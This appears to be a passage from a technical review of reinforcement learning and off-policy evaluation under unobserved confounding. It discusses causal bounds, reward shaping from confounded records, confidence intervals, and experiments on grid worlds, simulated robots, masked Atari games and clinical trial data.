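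Sampling error weakens the bounds further. *Efficient Transfer Learning via Causal Bounds* (2023) tested an algorithm of this kind on six actions. Bounds that ruled an action out greatly reduced exploration. But when one action's bounds had an estimation error of 0.1, the agent chose that action almost as often as plain UCB did. The bounds also made no difference for another action with the same true average, whose upper bound was above the best action's value.

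### Learning a treatment regime

In 2019 Zhang and Bareinboim extended the approach to dynamic treatment regimes. When the agent has no records, it keeps a set of plausible models whose transition probabilities and average outcomes are close to those observed in its own trials. Before each new patient, it finds the combination of model and regime with the highest value and follows that regime. If the chosen model was too optimistic, the results will eventually rule it out. The agent can pool trials of different regimes because it assigned all the treatments itself.

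When logged data are available, a plausible model must also respect causal bounds on every transition and on the final outcome. These bounds do not assume a memoryless confounder. They are the natural bounds at the first decision, but at later decisions they must allow for uncertainty about who would have reached each state.

In the drug example, 30 of every 100 patients took the drug and responded, and between 30 and 80 would respond if everyone took it. Suppose the doctor gives a second dose to 15 of the 30 recorded responders, and 9 of the 15 respond again. Then at least 9/80, or 11%, of all patients who would respond to the first dose would also respond to the second. At least 6 would not, so the share is at most 74/80, or 92.5%. If the confounder were memoryless, the limits would be 30% and 80%.

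Multiplying the limits for the two doses gives a rate of completing both between 0.30 × 0.11 = 0.03 and 0.80 × 0.925 = 0.74. The lower limit is looser than necessary, since 9 of the 100 patients completed the course. This matters little to an agent that ranks regimes by their upper limits, because the upper limit of 0.74 is sharp.

The bounds vary greatly in width in a simulated two-stage regime that Bareinboim and colleagues analyse. One transition probability with a true value of 0.426 has bounds of 0.419 and 0.434, while another with a true value of 0.450 has bounds of 0.007 and 0.992.

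Without the logged data, regret grows no faster than

289 H² D ln T / Δ

plus a small constant, where H is the number of decisions per patient, D is the number of combinations of states and actions, and Δ is the gap between the best regime and the closest inferior one. With causal bounds, only the inferior regimes whose upper limit exceeds the best regime's true value count towards Δ. The formula shows how regret grows, but it is of little use for planning a trial. With two decisions and only yes-or-no variables, D is 16, and the limit exceeds the number of patients until there are more than 200,000 of them, even if Δ is 1.

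In the simulations, the optimistic algorithm had much lower regret than a trial that kept assigning treatments at random. Adding bounds from the logged data reduced regret further under some parameter settings but not others. In one setting, the best regime had a value of 0.676, and the bounds capped an inferior regime's value at 0.628. The agent with bounds then did significantly better than the agent without them. In another setting, the inferior regime's upper bound was 0.988, above the best regime's value, and the two agents performed the same.

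### Using an upper bound to shape rewards

In problems with many steps, an agent may have to act for a long time before it learns whether an early action was good. *Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards to speed this up. Careless bonuses can change which policy is best, but *potential-based* shaping avoids this. It assigns a number φ(s), the potential, to every state and replaces the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

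r + γ φ(s′) − φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9, and an agent moves from a state with potential 5 to one with potential 8 and then to the end, where the potential is 0. The first bonus is 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. The second is 0 − 8 = −8, or −7.2 after discounting. The total is −5, the negative of the starting potential. Any other route from the same start gives the same total because the intermediate potentials cancel. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. This is true for any potential and any kind of hidden variable.

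A good potential is the optimal value of each state, V*(s). The best action then has an average shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead. But V* is what the agent is trying to learn, and estimates from confounded records can be badly wrong. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) instead uses an upper bound on V*, computed from the upper version of the causal Bellman optimality equation. If several demonstrators produced the records, the method computes a bound from each demonstrator's log and takes the lowest one in each state.

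An upper bound suits an agent that explores by optimism. After shaping, the best achievable value in a state is V*(s) − φ(s), which is zero or negative if φ is an upper bound on V*. An agent that starts with all its estimates at zero is therefore optimistic about everything it has not tried, but only by the difference between φ and V*. Li and colleagues use this in a version of Q-learning with UCB bonuses. In their regret bound, the terms for some clearly inferior actions grow with the fifth power of the episode length instead of the sixth, which makes those terms up to 20 times smaller for episodes of 20 steps.

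Li and colleagues illustrate the danger of naive potentials with a robot that cannot sense how large a step it needs to regain its balance. In records from an incompetent demonstrator who can sense this, being stable appears to be worth −42 and being unstable −23, so shaping with these values would reward the robot for losing its balance. The paper's upper bounds, 9.5 for the stable state and 9.0 for the unstable one, rank the two states correctly. Under the example's own rules, however, a stable robot that always takes small steps earns 1 at each of the ten steps to its goal. The stable state should therefore be worth 10, not the reported 5.5, which means 9.5 is not an upper bound.

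#### Windy grids

Li and colleagues' main tests use four small grid worlds in which an agent walks to a goal while wind pushes it off course. The agent loses 0.1 for each step, gains 0.2 for a coin, and loses 1 for touching lava, which also ends the episode. The demonstrators could sense the wind, which the learning agent cannot. In two of the worlds, one demonstrator crossed a dangerous northern passage only when the air was still, so that route looks safe in the records, which omit the wind.

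The table shows the share of states in which each method learned the best action. The naive methods estimate values from each demonstrator's records, then shape rewards with either the average or the highest estimate. BCQ is a deep-learning method that learns from logged data.

| Method | No lava | Lava, easy | Lava, hard | Lava maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal upper bound | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
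| Naive values, average | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Naive values, highest | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| BCQ | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| No shaping | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The causal bounds gave clearly better results in the three worlds with lava, where following a demonstrator's route without sensing the wind is dangerous. In the world without lava, all the shaped methods did about equally well, and BCQ did slightly better. The algorithm without shaping is a weak baseline. Li and colleagues expected it to do badly because it assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and starts with estimates that are far too high. They also averaged the regret curves over only three runs.

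#### Simulated robots

Juliani and colleagues test the idea on their simulated robots. They take public records of robots with full sensors, delete one or more sensor readings, and train a new agent that lacks the same readings. The 18 tasks cover four walking or hopping robots and two jobs for a robotic hand. Every agent uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous control. Two baselines shape rewards with quantities learned from the records by methods that ignore confounding. CQL learns cautious Q-values, and T-REX infers a reward function from demonstrations. A third baseline, recurrent SAC, uses no shaping but has a memory of earlier observations.

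The table gives the best average score during training for six of the 18 tasks, then summarizes the results for all 18 relative to SAC without shaping.

| Robot and missing readings | No shaping | CQL | T-REX | Recurrent | Causal bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 1,096 | 1,344 | 2,432 | 2,762 |
| Hopper, forward velocity | 3,321 | 1,038 | 2,862 | 2,878 | 3,183 |
| Hopper, torso and joint angles | 304 | 557 | 310 | 460 | 305 |
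| Half-cheetah, front tip angle | 2,013 | 2,039 | 2,059 | 7,957 | 2,055 |
| Walker, forward velocity | 3,640 | 3,766 | 2,830 | 1,105 | 4,295 |
| Ant, one torso angular velocity | 3,750 | 3,190 | 3,662 | 1,225 | 2,963 |
| Mean of all 18 ratios | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Median of all 18 ratios | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.09 |

Shaping with the causal bound beat no shaping in 15 of the 18 tasks, but the typical gain was modest. On average, the score with shaping was 1.29 times the score without it. That falls to about 1.14 times if we exclude one hopper task, where the score rose from 372 to 1,442. Many of the differences are also smaller than the variation between runs, and each task had five runs (three for recurrent SAC).

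Juliani and colleagues tuned the size of the shaping bonus for each robot, choosing the value that performed best. The unshaped agent had no bonus to tune, so the tuning may have favoured all the shaped methods. On the hopper, the gains tended to be larger when future rewards depended more on the missing reading, but when all the torso and joint angles were missing, no method learned a useful policy.

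Recurrent SAC's success on the half-cheetah fits the earlier discussion of persistent confounders. A joint's angle carries over from one moment to the next, so an agent with a memory can partly infer it from earlier observations. But on the walker, the ant and the robotic hand, recurrent SAC mostly did worse than the agent without a memory.

These experiments do not really test guaranteed bounds. The missing angles and velocities persist over time, which violates the memoryless assumption. The method also uses the highest recorded reward as the upper limit on rewards, and it averages over the recorded actions instead of searching for the best one. Both shortcuts can put the potential below V*. The bonuses also do not cancel exactly, because the listed settings use a discount factor of 1 for shaping and 0.99 for learning. This leaves an extra 1% of the next state's potential in each bonus,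 which could slightly change which policy is best.

### What do wrong bounds cost?

An invalid bound can make the clipping algorithm keep choosing the worse action. Suppose 80% of the people in a log took action A, with an average reward of 0.2. No recorded reward exceeds 1, so the analyst assumes that none can. The upper bound for A is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. But the other 20% would each have earned 3 from A, so its true average is 0.76. If action B is worth 0.5, the agent will almost always choose B, because its estimate for A can never exceed 0.36. It loses an average of 0.26 per round, or about 2,600 over 10,000 rounds, and more trials of B never reveal the mistake. A few forced trials of A probably would, because a single reward of 3 shows that rewards can exceed 1.

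Wrongly assuming that a confounder is memoryless can have the same effect. In the three-visit course from earlier sections, the upper limit on the completion rate under universal treatment is 0.51 if the confounder is memoryless and 0.72 if it may persist. An agent that relied on the 0.51 limit could permanently reject a regime with a completion rate of 0.70 in favour of one with a rate of 0.60. The bounds for treatment regimes described above avoid this mistake because they allow the confounder to persist.

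With exact potential-based shaping, a wrong potential leaves the best policy unchanged, so an agent that keeps exploring can still find it. But a wrong potential slows learning, and the slowdown can be severe. On the hopper without its forward velocity, shaping with CQL's values cut the best score reached within the million training steps allowed from 3,321 to 1,038.

A potential below V* is especially harmful to an agent that relies on optimism, because estimates that start at zero then undervalue good actions. Li and colleagues' algorithm can produce such a potential even when the confounder is memoryless, because it skips any action that nobody took in a given state. If everyone in the records took an action that earns 0.2 and the untried alternative earns 1, the computed bound is 0.2. Using the highest possible reward for the missing action would keep the bound valid but make the potential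 less informative about which states are worth reaching.

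## Do the methods work with finite data and large problems?

An analyst calculates causal bounds from frequencies, such as the share of patients who took a drug and recovered, and has to estimate those frequencies from a limited number of records. If there are too many states to list, a neural network also has to approximate the bounds. Both steps add error, so an estimated interval can miss the true value even when every causal assumption holds.

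### Confidence intervals around the bounds

Suppose the clinic in the drug example has 1,000 records. The lower limit on the recovery rate under universal treatment is 0.30, the share of patients who took the drug and recovered. The upper limit is 0.80, which adds the share of patients who were untreated. The estimates of these limits have standard errors of about 0.014 and 0.013, respectively. Extending both ends by 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.272 to 0.825. Such an interval contains the whole identified set in at least about 95% of samples.

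Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, point out that a researcher may want to cover only the true recovery rate, which takes a shorter interval. The true rate can't be close to both 0.30 and 0.80. If it is 0.30, the interval will miss it only if the estimated lower end is too high. The whole 5% allowance for error can therefore go to one end, so extending each end by 1.645 standard errors is enough. The interval then runs from 0.276 to 0.821. The choice hardly matters here, because the identified set accounts for 0.50 of the total width of about 0.55.

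The shorter interval fails when the identified set is narrow compared with the sampling error. If 99.9% of the 1,000 patients took the drug, the set is only 0.001 wide. The true rate is then close to both ends, and an error in either direction can exclude it, so 1.645 standard errors cover it only about 90% of the time. The interval would also be shorter than the usual one for a clinic where everybody took the drug, although that clinic's records are more informative. Imbens and Manski fix this with a multiplier C that solves

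Φ(C + W / SE) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, W is the estimated width of the set and SE is the larger of the two standard errors. C is 1.96 when the width is zero, about 1.68 when the width equals one standard error, and close to 1.645 for wide sets.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that this result relies on a previously unnoticed assumption that the estimate of the set's width is unusually precise when the set is narrow. Natural bounds satisfy this assumption because their width depends on the share of people who did not take the action, and the standard error of a share shrinks as the share approaches zero. Other bounds may not satisfy it, and Stoye also analyses the problem without this assumption.

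### Taking the best of several estimated limits

Many of the tighter bounds take the highest of several lower limits and the lowest of several upper limits. Balke and Pearl's instrumental-variable bounds do this, as do bounds that combine the records of several doctors. When these limits are estimated, the highest lower limit is often one whose estimate happened to come out too high.

Suppose eight clinics have 100 records each, and the true limits at every clinic are 0.30 and 0.80. The highest estimated lower limit will average about 0.365, and the lowest estimated upper limit about 0.74. The combined interval will therefore average about 0.38 wide instead of 0.50. If the true recovery rate is 0.30, the interval will exclude it about 99% of the time.

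The usual measures of uncertainty do not solve this problem. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) notes that the standard error of the selected limit ignores the uncertainty in the others. Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, say that the standard bootstrap, which resamples the data, is not generally reliable here.

Chernozhukov and colleagues subtract k standard errors from every lower limit and add k standard errors to every upper limit before taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. A noisier estimate gets a larger correction, so it is less likely to be selected by luck. In the example, k ≈ 1.4 puts the combined lower limit at or below the true one about half the time, and k ≈ 2.5 does so about 95% of the time. They aim for "at least half the time" because other researchers had shown that an exactly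 unbiased estimate is generally impossible.

In sequential problems, the bias can be downward or upward. The causal Bellman equation's lower limit uses the lowest estimated value among the possible next states. That value tends to be too low, which widens the interval but keeps it valid. Choosing the action with the highest Q⁻ tends to overstate the chosen policy's guaranteed value. An analyst who searches many policies for the best worst case should therefore evaluate the selected policy on fresh records.

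### Learning the limits one record at a time

*Temporal-difference learning* estimates the value of each state by adjusting it slightly after every recorded step. Zhang and Bareinboim adapt it to the causal Bellman equation. For the lower limit and a target policy that prescribes one action per state, the update works as follows:

1. Read a record with state s, action a, reward r and next state s′.
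2. If the policy prescribes a in state s, set the target to r + γV(s′).
3. If it prescribes something else, ignore what happened next and set the target to L + γ min V, the lowest possible reward plus the discounted value of the state that currently looks worst.
4. Move V(s) a small fraction of the way towards the target.

The upper limit uses the highest reward and the best state instead. If the target policy is random, the update averages the two targets, weighting them by the policy's probability of choosing the recorded action.

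Standard methods divide by the probability that the behaviour policy chose the action. Zhang and Bareinboim avoid this because the true probability depends on the hidden variable. Their update doesn't need the recorded probability P(a | s) either, because the share of records that match the policy gives the two targets the right weights.

In the clinic with the recurring illness, suppose the current estimate for always treating is V = 2. A treated patient who recovers gives a target of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and any other patient gives a target of 1.8. Since 30% of patients are treated and recover, the average target is 2.1, so V tends to rise. For any V, the average error is 0.3 − 0.1V, which is zero at V = 3, the lower limit found earlier by solving the equation.

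The full algorithm uses *eligibility traces*, which also pass each correction back to states visited earlier in the same episode. For a policy that prescribes one action per state, a trace ends at the first step where the demonstrator departed from the policy. A companion algorithm bounds Q-values and uses each record to update the limits for every action, including those the demonstrator did not take.

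Zhang and Bareinboim prove that both algorithms converge to the correct limits with probability 1 for any behaviour policy, provided the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The proof covers a version that applies corrections at the end of each episode, but the algorithm they list updates after every step. The theorem does not give the number of records needed, and the algorithms do not produce confidence intervals.

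One experiment used 50,000 samples from the nine-square windy grid described earlier, whose records leave out the wind. Q-learning, one-step temporal-difference learning and ordinary eligibility traces all missed the true values. The causal versions reproduced the bounds found by solving the equation directly, and those bounds contain the true values.

In a second test, the demonstrator always moved to the middle column and then down towards the goal. The target policy included some actions that this demonstrator never took. Standard methods divide by the probability of an action, so they had to replace the zero probabilities with a small positive number, and they again missed the true values. The causal algorithms still gave informative bounds.

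These tests, in which the wind is memoryless by design, confirm that the algorithms compute the right limits when their assumptions hold. Zhang and Bareinboim had so many samples for nine squares that they considered the sampling error too small to show, so the tests reveal little about how the algorithms behave with sparse records.

### Caution about scarce data is a different thing

Many cautious methods for *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from a fixed set of records, lower the estimated value of actions with few records because those estimates are unreliable. This penalty shrinks as records accumulate, even though more records don't reduce the uncertainty from hidden confounding.

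The table compares the two kinds of caution in the drug example. The first subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the recovery rate among treated patients, and the second subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the natural lower limit. In the responder model, the true recovery rate under universal treatment is 0.30.

| Number of records | Cautious about scarce data only | Cautious about confounding too |
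|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.464 | 0.210 |
| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.272 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.599 | 0.299 |

The two approaches differ most for uncommon actions. If doctors gave a drug to 1% of a million patients, there would be 10,000 records of its use. That is enough to estimate the recorded recovery rate to within about one percentage point, but the natural bounds would still be 99 points wide.

The two kinds of caution can still lead to similar policies, because both discourage actions the demonstrator rarely took. If a policy can do well on a test just by imitating the demonstrator, the test can't show which kind of caution was responsible.

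### From nine squares to video games

A *deep Q-network*, or DQN, is a neural network that takes an image of a game's screen and estimates a Q-value for each action. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains such a network on the causal Bellman optimality equation. Each record supplies a target for every action. The target for the demonstrator's action is based on what followed it, and the targets for all other actions are worst-case values.

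The algorithm looks for the worst state only within a random sample. The lowest value in a sample is never below the lowest value overall, so sampling can only raise the computed bound. The network also makes errors. The result therefore approximates the lower bound but is not guaranteed to be a valid one.

In the confounded version of Pong, the learner cannot see the opponent or the score, but the demonstrator can. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better in the records than they would be for a player who can't see the opponent. The causal DQN learned to place the ball in the corners, where the opponent could not return it. It scored 21.0, against 20.8 for the demonstrator and less than −20 for every ordinary DQN.

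In the other eleven games, masks hide different parts of the screen. Most of the masks cover scores or remaining lives. Some also hide information that matters for play, such as the radar in ChopperCommand, the gopher's tunnels in Gopher and half of the ring in Boxing. In Qbert, the demonstrator sees colours and the learner sees shades of grey.

The table gives scores after a million training steps, averaged over five runs. The "own play" column is for an ordinary DQN that learns by playing the masked game. The two "records" columns are for ordinary DQNs that learn from the demonstrator's play, and the second of these also has a memory of earlier screens.

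| Game | Demonstrator | Own play | Records | Records, with memory | Causal DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 232 | 44 | 38 | 59 | 283 |
| Asterix | 3,081 | 650 | 429 | 479 | 2,587 |
| Boxing | 89 | −1 | −10 | −7 | 72 |
| Breakout | 219 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 131 |
| ChopperCommand | 1,280 | 1,192 | 1,076 | 1,116 | 1,658 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 486 | 7,327 |
| KungFuMaster | 35,400 | 12,416 | 13,674 | 6,526 | 44,196 |
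| MsPacman | 2,317 | 1,192 | 882 | 787 | 1,748 |
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 | 21.0 |
| Qbert | 4,421 | 323 | 209 | 254 | 4,459 |
| RoadRunner | 16,561 | 1,154 | 1,168 | 484 | 27,414 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 165 | 980 |

The causal DQN had the highest score of the four learners in every game and beat the demonstrator in seven. Its score averaged 1.04 times the demonstrator's, compared with 0.13 or less for the others.

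These gains are large, but it is unclear how much of them comes from handling confounding. An ordinary DQN trained on someone else's play can fail even without hidden variables, because it tends to overestimate the value of actions the demonstrator rarely tried. The causal DQN avoids this by assigning worst-case values to actions not taken. The baselines don't include a learner that imitates the demonstrator or an offline method that is conservative where data are scarce, and either might also have done well. Repeating the comparison with the full screen visible would help show how much the masks matter. The DQN that learned from its own play also had little time to train, since it usually began to improve only after about three million steps.

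The games also violate the equation's memoryless assumption. The hidden variable persists because an opponent's position carries over from one frame to the next. The demonstrator has a memory, so its actions can depend on much earlier screens. The detailed algorithm replaces some of the demonstrator's actions with random ones, so the records include actions that ordinary logged data might lack.

When trained on records from a second, stronger demonstrator, the causal DQN averaged 0.55 times the demonstrator's score. In Boxing it scored −17 because this demonstrator fought in the half of the ring that the mask covered. When the mask covered the other half, the causal DQN reached the maximum of 100. In Asterix it scored 586, against 250,182 for the demonstrator. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this demonstrator often had several good actions to choose from, which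 a DQN can't represent well because it always picks a single action.

### An efficient estimator for one decision

For a single decision with a limit Λ on the strength of confounding, the formula for the sharp bound depends on estimates of several quantities, such as the probability of each treatment and the cut-off for the worst outcomes. Inserting these estimates directly carries their errors over to the bound. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* estimates the leading part of the resulting bias and subtracts it. The corrected estimator is *efficient*, meaning that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance.

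The method has a finite-sample guarantee, but it is loose. With 95% probability, no candidate policy's true value is worse than its estimated worst case by more than a margin. For outcomes between −1 and 1 and Λ = 2, the margin is about 0.48 with 10,000 records, even before adding a term for the complexity of the policies. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 900,000 records.

The simulations use a hidden fair coin that pushes the odds of treatment to the limits that Λ allows. The table shows how much each learned policy improved on treating a random half of the patients. Ordinary reweighting and the "doubly robust" method, which combines reweighting with a model of the outcomes, both ignore hidden confounding. The last two methods received the true value of Λ.

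| True Λ | Ordinary reweighting | Doubly robust | Kallus and Zhou | Efficient and sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The ordinary methods did best when confounding was weak, and the sharp estimator did best from Λ = 4 upwards. In a separate test where the true Λ was 7, the sharp estimator still beat the doubly robust method when Λ was set as high as 100. But the simulation's equations imply that treating nobody would improve on random treatment by 1.00, so from Λ = 6 upwards every learned policy was worse than treating nobody.

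*Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2018) had used the same equations to test a method that leaves patients untreated whenever the bounds on the treatment's effect on them include zero. With 1,000 records and a true Λ of about 4.5, the method's policy scored 1.63 on the same scale, close to the best possible 1.68, while a policy that ignored confounding scored 1.36. The method did well partly because it defaults to no treatment, and never treating anyone is already a good policy in this simulation.

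*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* also uses data from the International Stroke Trial, which compared aspirin, heparin, both and neither. To create unobserved confounding, it removes 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then deletes the blood pressure variable. The aim is to choose treatments that lengthen survival. Because the original trial was randomized, one can estimate the value of any policy without bias.

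The sharp estimator found the best policy of all the methods with Λ set to 24, which is surprisingly high. If each treatment originally went to a quarter of the patients, about 12% of the remaining patients with high pressure are untreated, compared with 29% of those with low pressure. The odds of being untreated therefore differ by a factor of about 3.1, and a Λ of that size is enough to describe the planted confounding. The method did well over a range of values and poorly only at very small ones, but an analyst without the trial's answers couldn't have known that 24 would work best.

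### Checking bounds against the truth

In a simulation, the researcher creates the confounder and knows the true values, so they can count how often the bounds contain them. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (Zhang, 2026) does this for continuous treatments, such as doses. The bounds assume that outcomes and treatment choices change smoothly, at rates the analyst must specify. In 1,000 artificial models, the bounds contained every true average tested. They also contained all 75 true averages in a model built from the stroke trial's data, and their mean width was less than 4% of the outcome's range. A method that assumes no hidden confounding covered between 4% and 14% of the true values.

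Perfect coverage is less impressive when a theorem proves that the bounds are valid and the simulation satisfies its assumptions, because only sampling or programming errors can then make the bounds fail. One rival method in Zhang's comparison also had perfect coverage, but only because its sensitivity parameter was set using the true answers, which nobody has for ordinary clinical records.

A randomised trial can estimate the true value, but some bounds are easier to test this way than others. If the trial's patients resemble those in the records, natural bounds will contain the true value apart from sampling error, so agreement with the trial proves little. Narrower bounds can exclude the true value if they assume too little confounding. In the drug example, Λ = 2 gives a recovery rate between 0.45 and 0.70 under universal treatment. If a large trial of similar patients found a rate of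 0.35, that would show that the confounding was stronger than Λ = 2 allows.

The Women's Health Initiative ran a trial and an observational study of hormone therapy in parallel, so their results can be compared. Kallus and colleagues estimated the therapy's effect on systolic blood pressure by age, using 14,266 women from the trial and 2,657 from the observational study. The observational data suggested a significant benefit for women aged 62 to 73, even after adjustment for recorded characteristics. The trial showed the opposite pattern, with a benefit only among the youngest women and no significant effect above 67.

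With Λ = 1.22, the bounds from the observational data include zero for nearly all women. Without the trial, an analyst could therefore have seen that fairly weak confounding might explain the apparent benefit. But choosing Λ would have been difficult. Leaving out any one recorded variable changed the odds of treatment by a factor of at most 1.17, so an analyst who set Λ to 1.17 might still have recommended the therapy at some ages.

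This comparison supports using bounds as a warning, but it does not measure their coverage, because Kallus and colleagues checked whether the intervals included zero and did not report how often they contained the trial's estimates. The women in the two studies may also have differed in ways that changed the therapy's effect. Kallus and Zhou's test of learned policies, described earlier, used data from the same two studies, so it adds little independent evidence.

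Both tests concern a single decision. An equivalent test of bounds on Q-values would need a trial that randomises treatment at every stage, and ordinary records of similar patients. One such trial would check the intervals for only a few policies in one setting, so estimating how often the bounds hold in practice would take many such trials.
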